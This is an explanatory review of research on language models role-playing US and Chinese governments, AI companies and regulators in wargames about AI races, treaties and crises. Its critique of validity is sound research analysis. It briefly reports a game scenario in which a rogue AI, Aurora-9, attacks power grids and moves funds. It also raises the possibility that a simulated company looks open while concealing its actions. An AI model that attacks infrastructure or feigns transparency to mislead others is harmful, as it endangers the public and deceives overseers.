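# Language models role-playing rival governments and leaders in AI race and treaty scenarios

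## How a language model is made to play a government

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the role of a government. A researcher describes a situation, instructs the model to answer as the US government, the Chinese government or a named leader, and reads what the simulated government does. The format comes from wargames and tabletop exercises, which are structured exercises in which players make decisions for opposing sides. Human teams have used them to rehearse situations other than war, including disasters, political crises and races to build advanced AI.

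Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and reported that military organisations have begun to use language models in them. Part of the appeal is speed. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, automated an exercise that takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more, and their version finished in under a minute on a consumer graphics card. A planner can therefore simulate Beijing's response to a treaty a hundred times in a morning, though the value of the results depends on how the model produces them.

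### From text predictor to "the government of China"

In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of books, news, web pages and code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a speech by Barack Obama, a model needs some internal model of Obama. The same is true of a statement by the Chinese foreign ministry. Pre-training thus produces something like an author who can write a very large number of characters, including governments.

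Post-training is the later training that turns the predictor into a helpful assistant that behaves consistently and refuses some requests. Developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforce the helpful and accurate replies, and discourage the harmful ones. The model then plays the Assistant unless someone asks it to play another character.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default inside three open models. They prompted each model to play 275 roles and compared its internal activity across them. The roles differed most along a line with consultants, reviewers and analysts at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default Assistant sat close to the consultants' end. In one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, the traits nearest the default included "strategic", "patient" and "diplomatic". A patient and diplomatic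 default matters a good deal if the model is playing a desperate government, though the three models are small by the standards of late 2026 and the details may not carry over to newer ones.

A role prompt tells the model which state to play and gives it background, aims and constraints. The prompt doesn't change the trained model, only the text it has to continue. A simulated Chinese government is therefore a mixture of writing by and about that government, what the designer put in the prompt, and whatever remains of the Assistant, the character the model was trained to play by default.

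A model's training can show in how it plays a role. Matlin and colleagues warn that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty may make it harder for a model to play an adversary who has none of these qualities. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes wargames that the CIA ran with the technology investor In-Q-Tel. It reports that a small model often leaned towards negotiation even when its assigned character would not have, and that a larger model did so less.

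### A treaty to put to Beijing

A concrete proposal makes the rest easier to follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, holds that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty to prevent that. MIRI's *Summary* sets out the terms, which measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses:

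- The draft prohibits any training above 10^24 operations, and any post-training above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need monitoring and the approval of American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, has to move into a monitored facility.
- An Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with the United States and China as its only members and decides by unanimity, so each has a veto.
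- Signatories can request short-notice "challenge inspections" and have five days to respond to an inquiry. Against a state or group that tries to build superintelligence they may use sanctions and, in the last resort, targeted cyber or military action.
- A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, and the others may use that time to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

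In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will does not yet exist. They suggest starting with a joint pledge against uses such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, then adding regular disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed ceiling. This is awkward for Beijing, because China could keep using the models it already has but could not train another on that scale.

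It is more useful to ask a model playing Beijing about specific provisions of the treaty than to ask "Would you sign?", since a bare yes or no tells a planner almost nothing. For example, would China admit American inspectors to its data centres, and to which ones? Would a veto on the Council make up for a ceiling below what Chinese companies have already reached? If Washington requested a challenge inspection of a site that the military also uses, what would happen in the five days? At which stage of the gradual path would China stop?

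A useful answer would list the articles that Beijing would accept, amend or refuse, and what it would want in exchange. It would give reasons that a reader can check against Chinese interests and past conduct, identify the parts of the Chinese state likely to disagree, and explain what would change the decision. It would also be specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike "China supports cooperation while safeguarding its sovereignty", which is compatible with any decision from signing to refusing.

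### One turn, step by step

The designer first writes a briefing that gives the date, the state of the AI race, what each side knows, and what has just happened. It might open with Washington offering the MIRI draft, which rests on the belief that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. If the briefing states this as a fact, the simulated Beijing accepts a premise that the real one may not, and the setup nearly guarantees a high rate of signatures.

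The designer next writes the role prompt, which can have the model play the whole Chinese state as a single character or as a team. A single character is simpler but leaves out disagreements between ministries. In Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen's software, each team member drafts a response and a designated leader merges the drafts. The designer then has to specify what the government wants. Brennan and colleagues drew on public sources such as Wikipedia for characters modelled on historical foreign leaders.

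In a test by Hogan and Brennen, the wording of the leaders' prompts strongly affected whether two invented countries fought over a disputed province. They gave each leader either a "dove" prompt, which put avoiding war first, or a "hawk" prompt, which put the national cause first even if that meant war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 when only one leader was a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks. This is reassuring evidence that the model responds to its role, but using the method to learn about a real state is circular, because the planner would have to specify in the prompt how much Beijing would risk for its aims, which is what the planner does not know.

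The model then chooses its move, either from an action menu or in free text. An action menu is a fixed list, such as sign, refuse, make a counter-offer, delay, or sign and cheat. Menus make games easy to count and compare, but they exclude any move the designer did not think of. Two earlier model-played games that Hogan and Brennen mention allowed exactly 7 and 27 types of move. Their own software uses free text, prompting the model with "What action or actions do you take in response?" This allows unexpected moves, but someone must later decide whether "we accept in principle, pending technical consultations" counts as a yes.

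Players can move simultaneously or in sequence. In simultaneous play, each side writes its plan without seeing the other's, so neither Washington nor Beijing knows whether its rival will sign. In sequential play, Beijing reads Washington's move first and can make its own signature conditional on it. The designer also decides what each player sees. If both players in a treaty game read one complete record of events, each learns of the other's cheating at once. This assumes that verification works perfectly, when whether it would work is one of the main things the two governments would argue about.

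The adjudicator, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model, then decides what results from the moves. If Beijing signs a treaty and hides a cluster of 200 chips, for example, the adjudicator decides whether the inspectors find it. That decision determines whether cheating is worthwhile, and so how a sensible Beijing plays from then on. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argued that adjudicators are dominant players, though designers wrongly treat them as impartial controllers. A treaty on superintelligence is a novel problem with little experience or data behind it, and Downes-Martin argued that the usual adjudication methods become unreliable on such problems.

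Adjudication can follow fixed rules, free judgement or a mixture of the two. When a model judges freely, its instructions can be very short. Hogan and Brennen ask theirs to combine the players' plans into a narrative of the next month, and they found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce events that no player had ordered. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how consistent such rulings are by having AI judges rule twice on the same 378 scripted player actions from nine games, with the dice rolls held fixed. When the judges could only adjust a figure from a rulebook, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed on the second pass, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when they set the difficulty themselves. The test doesn't show which rulings were right, but a treaty's collapse in a game is weak evidence if the same judge might rule differently on a second pass.

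Finally, the software adds the outcome to the history, the running record of the game. The next turn begins with this longer history, the same role prompt and a new question. The adjudicator's account, including any mistakes, is now fact for every player. The designer chooses how much time each turn covers and how many turns there are, which determines whether a slow strategy has time to work.

A player's trajectory is the full sequence of its moves in one game. The software normally draws each reply with some randomness, so the same set-up yields different trajectories, and researchers run it many times to see the range. A result such as "Beijing signed in 30 of 100 games" describes one model under one prompt and should not be read as a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would sign. Hogan and Brennen caution against putting much trust in their raw probabilities.

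### Four standards of credibility

People who call a simulation "realistic" can mean at least four things: that its decisions sound plausible, match those of expert human players, match the government's past decisions, or predict its future ones. A simulation can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Plausibility is how convincing a simulated decision looks to a reader. A simulated Politburo could produce one memo rejecting the MIRI draft and another accepting it. The first might argue that the ceiling lies below a model a Chinese company has already trained, that American inspectors would sit in Chinese data centres, and that the enforcement article could give legal cover to strikes on Chinese soil. The second might argue that Washington surrenders its lead, that China gets a veto in a council of two, and that every American laboratory has to stop as well. Both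 memos are fluent and cite real terms, and a China specialist might find either convincing, but at most one matches what Beijing would do. Since a language model can write a convincing case for almost any decision, a convincing case is very weak evidence that the real government would make that decision.

Mistaking a believable simulation for an accurate one is common, and Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) call it the "fluency fallacy" in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of 35 simulation papers, found that 22 relied on subjective judgements of believability as their only primary check, and 15 of those had no other validation. Where researchers compared simulated and human data quantitatively, the likeness was often much weaker than it had looked.

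A stronger test is to give expert human players and models the same briefing and compare their moves. Even a close match should be interpreted cautiously. *Bias Cascade* (2026) collects findings that models can approximate the average human response while losing the spread of opinion around it, or reach the right outcome through the wrong process. The experts are also only playing the role of Beijing, so matching them doesn't show that a model would act as the real government would. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, go further and argue that games played only by models yield data about models and none about human decisions. That seems right as a default, and overturning it in a particular case would require a comparison with people.

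Researchers can test a model's portrayal of a government against that government's past decisions. They can brief the model on the situation just before a decision, such as China's response to an American export control, and see whether it makes the same choice. But the model may have read about the outcome during training, in which case a match shows memory. The public record is also slanted. Panda and Reddie observe that states publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while the private discussions that probe those threats probably never reach the training text. Public statements about red lines in AI talks could easily be slanted in a similar way.

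A planner wants the last standard, a forecast written down before the government decides. Predictive validity is how well simulated decisions match what the real actor does. It can be tested against past decisions or new ones, but only new decisions rule out the possibility that the model is recalling the outcome. New decisions are also scarce, and Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) note in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that nobody can score a prediction about an event that never happens. If Washington never offers the treaty, nobody will be able to check the two memos against a real decision.

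How much this matters depends on how the simulation is used. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) accepts believability as adequate for brainstorming, but requires a plausible mechanism behind the behaviour when a simulation is used to explore unknown scenarios. Taillandier and colleagues similarly rate language models highly for serious games, allow them for generating hypotheses if the patterns persist when the prompts are rephrased and the model is changed, and consider precise prediction unsupported. So a planner could reasonably use the memo of refusal to find weak points in the draft treaty, but should not quote it as Beijing's position.

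### Four ways to go wrong

A language model stereotypes a state when it portrays the state as it is most often written about, exaggerating its traits and leaving out its internal differences. A stereotyped Chinese government would refuse foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty in every game, in much the same words, and no ministry would ever argue for admitting them.

Western-centric framing means describing another state's interests and options using concepts from Western, mostly English-language, writing. For example, a model playing China might treat the MIRI draft as a continuation of Soviet–American arms control and weigh only the options suggested by that history, while Chinese officials might start from a different question.

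Role drift occurs when a model gradually moves away from its assigned role during a simulation, often toward its default manner. For example, a model playing the Chinese government might bargain hard over chip limits in the first turn but volunteer concessions by the eighth, which an observer could mistake for successful diplomacy.

No government has yet had to decide whether to stop training larger AI models and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A model playing a government must therefore reason from older cases, such as nuclear treaties or chemical weapons inspections, and the choice of case may determine its answer before it considers AI itself. Human players would face the same problem.

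## Simulated AI races and AI crises with model players

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, in which one model plays the US government, another plays the Chinese government, and both are given the MIRI draft to see what they sign. There also seem to be no published games in which models play states that negotiate a pause or a limit on computing power, or that deter each other by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project. The gap is odd because such games cost very little to run, though some may exist in private.

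Most of the closest published work studies either bargaining or an AI race, but not both. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, and one of its three types of game is bargaining over a generic treaty. More capable models increased the total gains and also took more from weaker opponents. Treaty bargaining was more robust to unequal players than the other two games were. Still, a designer who has a strong American model play the United States and a weaker Chinese model play China risks getting terms that favour the United States for reasons unrelated to either country. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses a race between the two countries using game theory rather than language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has models play an idealised development race.

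One project, ETHGlobal's hackathon demo *DeAI simulation*, has models play the American and Chinese governments in an AI crisis. It opens three hours after a small laboratory in Dubai has built Aurora-9, an AI that crosses a threshold of general capability. Aurora-9 has released working attacks on the American power grid, Chinese water systems and European railways, and has moved billions of dollars to a public cryptocurrency address. It has also published a list of things it won't do to any government that doesn't try to seize it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the United States, China and the European Union, and Claude Opus 4.7 plays Aurora-9. They broadcast statements in a fixed order for fifty turns, and then the game stops.

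The developer, who reports no measurements, says that the four players usually disagree at the end about what has happened, and presents this as realistic. It may be realistic, but the game also has no adjudicator to decide whether the power came back on or whether a raid on the servers succeeded, so the players have only one another's statements to go on. Opus plays Aurora-9 because Sonnet refused the part about half the time once the exchange turned hostile. Anyone simulating a hostile government could run into the same problem, and a designer who keeps only the models that agree to play has already filtered the results.

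### Four companies under two states

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) describes a far more structured simulation, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026 as a proof of concept. Its architecture is loosely inspired by a simulation of nuclear crises, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Four companies race towards artificial general intelligence, each played by its own model: Claude for Anthropic, GPT for OpenAI, Gemini for Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek-Chat for DeepSeek. The first three operate under an American state and DeepSeek under a Chinese one.

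Each company manages computing power, capital and influence. Income depends on influence multiplied by computing power, so a company that leads in both widens its lead. The simulation caps the world's total computing power at the equivalent of 5,000 Nvidia H200 chips. AI can use at most half of the American state's computing power, but up to 80 per cent of China's. Each state also has a figure for how robust its chip supply is, which sets the price of computing power, and another for how fast it builds power stations and data centres.

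The designers also score the values of companies and states on four scales from 0 to 100: time horizon, transparency, risk tolerance and democratic tendency. A score can change by at most five points per turn, and a company's values are linked to those of its state.

In each turn, which represents a year, a company can take up to two actions from a menu of seven. It can buy computing power, speed up its state's infrastructure, invest, build influence, reduce a competitor's influence, publish a narrative that shifts anyone's values, or lobby its state to move closer to the company's own. The turn then runs as follows:

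1. The states' computing power grows by a fixed rule, and any scheduled event takes place.
2. The companies write out their reasoning and propose actions simultaneously.
3. A "Jury of Alignment" checks each proposal against the company's resources and assigned values. A company can revise twice before it forfeits the turn.
4. The software carries out the approved actions and rations computing power if a country's companies ask for more than it has.
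5. A "Grand Jury" gives the world a prosperity score and gives each company an alignment score for its conduct that turn.
6. A "MacroJury" updates the values of the two states, and the software calculates the totals.

Claude, GPT and Gemini are on all three juries, but nobody plays the US or Chinese government. The MacroJury decides how each state's values changed over the year by taking the median of the three models' answers. Everything else about the states follows from rules, scheduled events and what the companies do. In one scenario, the United States partly nationalises computing power and China puts its laboratories under state oversight. These are the largest decisions either government takes in any scenario, and the designers wrote both into the scenario in advance as events.

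A language model also generated the starting values, with some adjustments by hand. The simulated Chinese state therefore starts from one model's description of China and changes according to three models' predictions. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model in the project, is not on any jury.

The score that the companies try to raise has two parts:

formula score = 0.34 × computing power + 0.33 × capital + 0.33 × influence

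overall score = *w₁* × formula score + *w₂* × alignment score

The designers choose the weights *w₁* and *w₂*, and their choice can change which move is best. Suppose that buying chips would raise a company's formula score by 6 points and lower its alignment score by 4. If the formula counts for 80 per cent of the total and alignment for the rest, the purchase gains the company 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 points. If the formula counts for 20 per cent, the same purchase loses 2 points. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L observed this effect. With more weight on the formula, the companies bought computing power and invested. With more weight on alignment, they held back in the compute race and sent more honest messages. The designers' scoring rewarded this restraint, so it doesn't show that AI companies would restrain themselves under pressure.

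The designers ran dozens of three-turn games, but they describe the results as preliminary and give no statistics. A breakthrough in understanding how AI models work internally led players towards transparency, while nationalisation led them to accumulate resources. Claude improved most from its starting point in every batch of tests, and newer versions of a model beat older ones. No company ever achieved what the designers call a dominant win, which requires twice the runner-up's score. Because each model plays only its own developer, the games don't show whether Claude's results came from Anthropic's good position, Claude's skilful play, or a jury that includes Claude and favours Claude's writing style.

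Games in which the companies used their private message channel ended with higher prosperity scores. The designers had included the channel because an earlier study reported that communication raised cooperation between models from 0 to 96.7 per cent. But the channel was open in every game, so companies already inclined to cooperate may simply have used it more. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tests the effect of messages better, because the researchers decide which games include them. Its models represent unnamed nations that compete for points. In the games with messages, each nation sends one short, non-binding sentence before it acts, and these messages made play more stable.

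The menu is the main limitation for studying treaties, because none of the seven actions is an international agreement. A company can't propose a limit on training runs, and the two states can't propose anything at all. Cooperation can only show up as friendly messages, unused opportunities or a drift in values. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L would like to add coordination agreements, safety commitments with verifiable compliance and punishment for defectors, among other things. Three turns would also be short for a treaty game. Under the MIRI draft, a state has to give a year's notice before it leaves, so a state that signed in the first turn and gave notice in the second would be out just as the game ended.

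### Why did DeepSeek become more open?

In the test games, DeepSeek consistently raised its own transparency and democratic tendency, apparently against the values on its sheet. The shift was steady but limited, since the cap of five points a turn allowed a change of at most 15 points on either scale in one game. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L say they aren't certain of the cause but offer some guesses, and the set-up suggests others.

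One of their guesses is that the architecture encourages alignment. The Grand Jury marks every company's conduct, the marks count towards the total, and a company that starts with low transparency has plenty of room to improve. If this is right, the effect should shrink when the alignment score has no weight, and an American company with DeepSeek's starting values should behave the same way.

They also suggest that China may gain if the United States slows down to concentrate on alignment. On this account, DeepSeek is playing well by promoting openness, because it is short of chips and its richer rivals will give up more if they follow. The designers think hidden information might change DeepSeek's behaviour. That would fit this account, since a company that could conceal its actions might get the benefits of looking open without being open. The game logs contain each player's written reasoning,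 so someone could check whether such a plan ever appears in DeepSeek-Chat's reasoning.

A more mundane possibility is role drift, in which DeepSeek-Chat slips out of a secretive role and back towards its default behaviour. If so, it should become more open whichever company it plays, including Anthropic.

Alternatively, the sheet may be wrong. A language model supplied the starting values and may have described a generic secretive Chinese company. The real DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, which its American rivals in this game mostly don't do with their best models. DeepSeek-Chat could have ignored the sheet and played the company described in its training text. If so, Claude or GPT would also drift towards openness when playing DeepSeek.

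Swapping the models between companies would help a lot in separating these explanations, but the designers don't report having tried it. The scoring explanation looks the most likely for now, because they did find that changing the weights changed how the companies played. It is also puzzling that the Jury of Alignment let the moves through, since its job includes checking proposals against a company's assigned values. Even if the pattern held up in every test, it would only describe a simulated company. No player represented the Chinese government, so the simulation didn't cover its willingness to open its data centres to inspectors.

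### An AI incident and a border crisis

Snow Globe, the software that Hogan and Brennen released in 2024, is old for this field, but its design would suit a treaty game well. Players write their moves in free text, so a state could propose anything. An agent called the "control" adjudicates, and it can also write the opening scenario or answer questions about a finished game. Players can all share one record of events, or each can have its own incomplete record, so Beijing could know about a hidden cluster of chips when Washington does not. People can take any role, including the control, through a web page. A China specialist could play Beijing against a simulated Washington, or rule on whether the inspectors find the chips.

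Hogan and Brennen demonstrated the software on two exercises. The first, HAIWIRE, is an existing tabletop exercise in which a group draws a random AI incident and then a series of complications. In the automated version, one model replaces the group. In their printed example, a company's chess-playing robot has broken the finger of a seven-year-old opponent. Playing the company's management, the model apologises, offers to support the child's medical treatment, investigates, promises a recall if it finds a defect, and plans better training. Employees then complain that they learned of the accident online, and the model promises regular forums, press releases and a role for staff in analysing incidents.

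The answer is sensible and reads like a corporate handbook. No lawyer warns that an apology might admit liability, and nobody asks what a recall would cost or who approved the robot. A real management team would probably argue about all three. Hogan and Brennen call the answer well-rounded, which is a judgement of its plausibility. They did not compare it with what human groups say when they draw the same card.

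The other exercise is a border crisis between two invented nuclear powers, Azuristan and Crimsonia. A province of Azuristan declares independence and asks Crimsonia for protection. In the printed game, Azuristan's president and Crimsonia's premier are both doves who offer talks and economic incentives. The control then has several leaders of the breakaway province defect to Azuristan, though neither government had arranged this. The defections give Azuristan an advantage, and in a treaty game a similar invention could decide whether the agreement survives.

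The only systematic check was the comparison of hawks and doves described earlier, in which war broke out in 1 of 20 games with no hawks, 4 with one hawk and 14 with two. With so few games, chance could easily explain the difference between 1 and 4, but not the rise to 14. Hogan and Brennen did not test a hawkish Azuristan against a dovish Crimsonia, and each game had a single move covering one year. The result was still useful in 2024 because an earlier study had concluded that models were poor at taking a player's background into account.

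Researchers later tested whether Snow Globe was useful to people. In April 2025, Brennan and colleagues ran a game in which six participants worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants of different temperaments, such as a "Pacifist" and an "Aggressor". Participants rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. In an earlier trial, the team had tried to give each person a personalised assistant and was surprised by how similar the assistants turned out. Short character descriptions may therefore not be enough to make several simulated ministries behave differently.

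Brennan and colleagues also mention connecting Snow Globe to a database of 496 historical crises to supply ready-made scenarios. Researchers could also use it to measure how often the simulated leaders make the same choices as the real ones, at least for crises obscure enough that the model hasn't memorised the outcome, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

### Regulators, developers and users

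In a game with a few simple choices and known payoffs, a researcher can work out what a player who cared only about points would do, which is a great advantage over these richer simulations. For *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) took a game of this kind from earlier theoretical work. The players were two models that are now old, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral.

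The game has a user, a developer and a regulator, and the same model plays all three. The user either trusts an AI product and adopts it or refuses. The developer either follows the safety rules, which costs 0.5, or breaks them. The regulator is either strict, which costs money, or lenient. A strict regulator fines a developer that breaks the rules 1.5 and receives a bonus *b* from the government for catching it. With cheap regulation and dangerous unsafe products, the payoffs when the user trusts are:

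| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows rules | Strict | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Follows rules | Lenient | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Breaks rules | Strict | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + *b* |
| Breaks rules | Lenient | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

A user who refuses gets nothing, and the developer and regulator lose whatever they spent on safety or enforcement. The payoffs in the table also give the regulator a problem that treaty inspectors would recognise, because it does better by relaxing enforcement if every developer follows the rules, but once it relaxes, developers do better by cheating. If *b* is above 1, cheating makes strict enforcement worthwhile again, and the cycle restarts.

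In a variant called conditional trust, users can see the regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator is strict. A lenient regulator earns nothing, so being strict is the better choice as long as enforcement costs little. It is now a stable outcome for users to trust AI, developers to build safe products and regulators to enforce strictly, because no player gains by changing course alone. The opposite outcome, in which users refuse to adopt AI, developers cheat and regulators do nothing, is stable for the same reason.

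Buscemi and colleagues ran single rounds and ten-round games, and varied the cost of regulation, the danger of unsafe products and the bonus. In some further games they gave one player a personality, such as a risk-averse user or an aggressive developer. The two models often disagreed:

| Set-up | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| One round, ordinary trust | Users mostly refuse, developers vary, regulators are often strict | Similar when regulation is cheap; all three cooperate when it is expensive |
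| One round, conditional trust | More trust and more compliance | Users refuse, developers cheat, regulators are lenient |
| Ten rounds | Developers and regulators start well and get worse, and users stay wary | Cooperation dips and then recovers |
| One round, conditional trust, one player with a personality | Mostly refusal and cheating, with some exceptions | Mostly refusal and cheating |

A policy adviser who used these simulations in 2025 to test whether publishing regulators' reputations would build trust could have gotten a yes with GPT-4o and a no with Mistral Large. When regulation is cheap, both outcomes are stable under the game's payoffs, so the result depends on the model's own tendencies. Those tendencies are also fragile, since telling just one player to be cautious or bold moved most of GPT-4o's games from cooperation to mutual distrust.

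The payoffs do not easily explain why GPT-4o was so wary when it played a user. In some of the games, unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, and a user who trusts gets 0.8 even if the developer cheats. Refusing always gives 0, so trusting is better whatever the others do, but GPT-4o still mostly refused when regulation was expensive. Even with the harmful products in the table above, a user should trust if it expects more than one developer in eleven to follow the rules. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the model had absorbed real public distrust of AI from its training text. They also say it may have handled the numbers badly, and they call their interpretations hypotheses. Replaying the game with the same payoffs but the players renamed A, B and C would help to distinguish these two explanations.

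If the words "regulator" and "AI" can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do in a game this small, then "the Chinese government" and "American inspectors" could have the same effect in a treaty game. That would be harder to detect, because a treaty game has no payoff table to compare the model's choices against.

### From assumptions to outcomes

Researchers who build such games often make only limited claims about them. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to test theories of international relations, explicitly does not claim that the models directly mirror human decision-makers or states. *TradeWar* (2026), a trade negotiation game with anonymised parties, describes its scope as non-predictive.

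Planners can still use these simulations more narrowly, by changing one assumption at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A planner working on the MIRI draft might run one set of negotiations in which inspectors find a hidden cluster nine times in ten, and an otherwise identical set in which they find it one time in three. If the treaty collapses only in the second set, and does so with several different models in the roles, the planner has learned that the case for the treaty depends heavily on detection and should find out how good detection would be. Using several models is essential because GPT-4o and Mistral Large played so differently from identical payoffs.

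A planner could not learn from such games, however many were run, what Beijing thinks the odds of detection are or how much risk it would accept. The designer has to specify both or let the model fill them in. Either way they are guesses, and the game's results make decisions based on them look like China's own.

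## Models compared with human players in crisis games

A planner can check some of a game designer's guesses by having people play the same game and comparing their choices with the models'. People and models have both played a much simplified AI race, but the richer comparisons come from games about military and trade crises. Two of these are close to AI rivalry. In one, the players decide how far to trust an autonomous weapon, and in the other, the United States can cut China's supply of semiconductors.

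### An AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a US–China crisis game with national security experts and had OpenAI's models play the same game separately. The version in the conference proceedings covers 107 experts in 21 teams and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later revision covers 214 experts in 48 teams and adds GPT-4o. All three models are long out of date, so their particular behavior matters less now than what this kind of comparison can establish.

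The players take the roles of the deputy cabinet officials who advise the US President in a crisis. The scenario is set in 2026. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and some have fired on a helicopter. The carrier group has a new AI defence system that can choose targets and either fire by itself or leave the firing to a person. The President wants advice on using it and sets three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation.

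In the first move, each team chooses one or more of seven orders, such as "Hold fire unless fired upon". The researchers varied the system's accuracy in identifying threats (70–85 or 95–99 per cent) and its crew's training (basic or extensive) from team to team.

In the second move, the President has switched the system on, whatever the team advised, and the system has killed Chinese fishermen in the militia boats. Some teams then learn that China has declared the seas around Taiwan its internal waters and is taking control of the airspace. Others learn that China has condemned the United States and announced military exercises, but has called for calm and pulled its boats back. The teams choose from 14 responses, which range from diplomacy to invasion. A team's advice in the first move does not change what happens in the second, so the game consists of two separate decisions.

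In each simulated game, a single model wrote a conversation among six officials and then gave the team's decision. Each set-up had 80 games, ten for each combination of weapon accuracy, crew training and Chinese behaviour.

China's behaviour in the second move changed what the experts and all three models did, which is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to simulate governments. Neither accuracy nor training had a clear effect on the experts, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5 reacted to training. In the proceedings version, however, both models reacted to accuracy instead, so the results on accuracy and training look fragile.

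Lamparth and colleagues also compared how often people and models chose each of the 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the proceedings version, the counts were 13 for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. These counts may overstate agreement, since a modest sample can easily fail to reveal a real difference.

The score also treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 scores best, but it chose "Fire at Chinese vessels" in about 23 more games per hundred than either of the newer models. A planner would surely prefer a model that was right about opening fire, even if it was wrong about defence production.

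When the models differed from the experts, they didn't consistently lean towards war or peace. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, which is cautious. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI system choose targets while a person fired. In the second move, all three were more likely to increase defence production. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up reserves or starting a draft, GPT-4 favoured domestic intelligence and GPT-4o favoured special operations.

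When the researchers added the President's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 opened fire in about 17 more games per hundred, even though one of the three priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 didn't fire more often, but it chose two of the "hold fire" orders less often. Perhaps the models gave most weight to protecting American lives, which was listed first. A designer who gives a simulated Chinese government a ranked list of aims should check how much the ranking alone affects its decisions.

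### Six officials who hardly ever disagree

Lamparth and colleagues varied the length of the conversation that the model wrote before deciding. With no conversation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts. With a conversation of about a thousand words, they came closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to be more aggressive than the experts. Longer conversations also led all three models to choose more actions, which took them further from the experts.

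Part of the rise in aggression may come from the scoring. The researchers subtracted the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones and counted 12 of the 14 responses in the second move as aggressive, including intelligence gathering and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter". A team that chooses more responses will therefore usually score as more aggressive. The researchers acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

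The simulated conversations were poor. Each official made a short statement, usually agreed with the previous speaker, and almost never argued. Telling the model that the players had to reach agreement through discussion made no difference. The conversations were better with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and current models would probably improve on them, but that doesn't mean they argue as real officials do. If a simulated Chinese leadership immediately agrees to refuse inspectors, that may reflect how the model writes meetings.

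Changing the players' ages, genders and careers also had no significant effect on the models' decisions. The researchers found no significant difference even when they described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath.

This seems to contradict Hogan and Brennen's result, in which hawkish leaders went to war far more often than doves. The likely explanation is that Hogan and Brennen changed the leaders' aims, while Lamparth and colleagues changed the description of the person playing the official and kept the official's job and the President's priorities the same. The models and games also differed, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a designer who wants a cautious foreign ministry and a suspicious security service should give them different aims, because different personalities may have no effect.

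A smaller game suggests that neither people nor models are consistently more aggressive. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game, held at George Mason University in December 2023 using a modified Stanford scenario about the Taiwan Strait. One committee of people and one simulated by GPT-4 each advised the United States, and a human team played China against both. The human committee was more aggressive. It threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 sought talks. The China team backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it attacked two Taiwanese island groups to prepare for an invasion.

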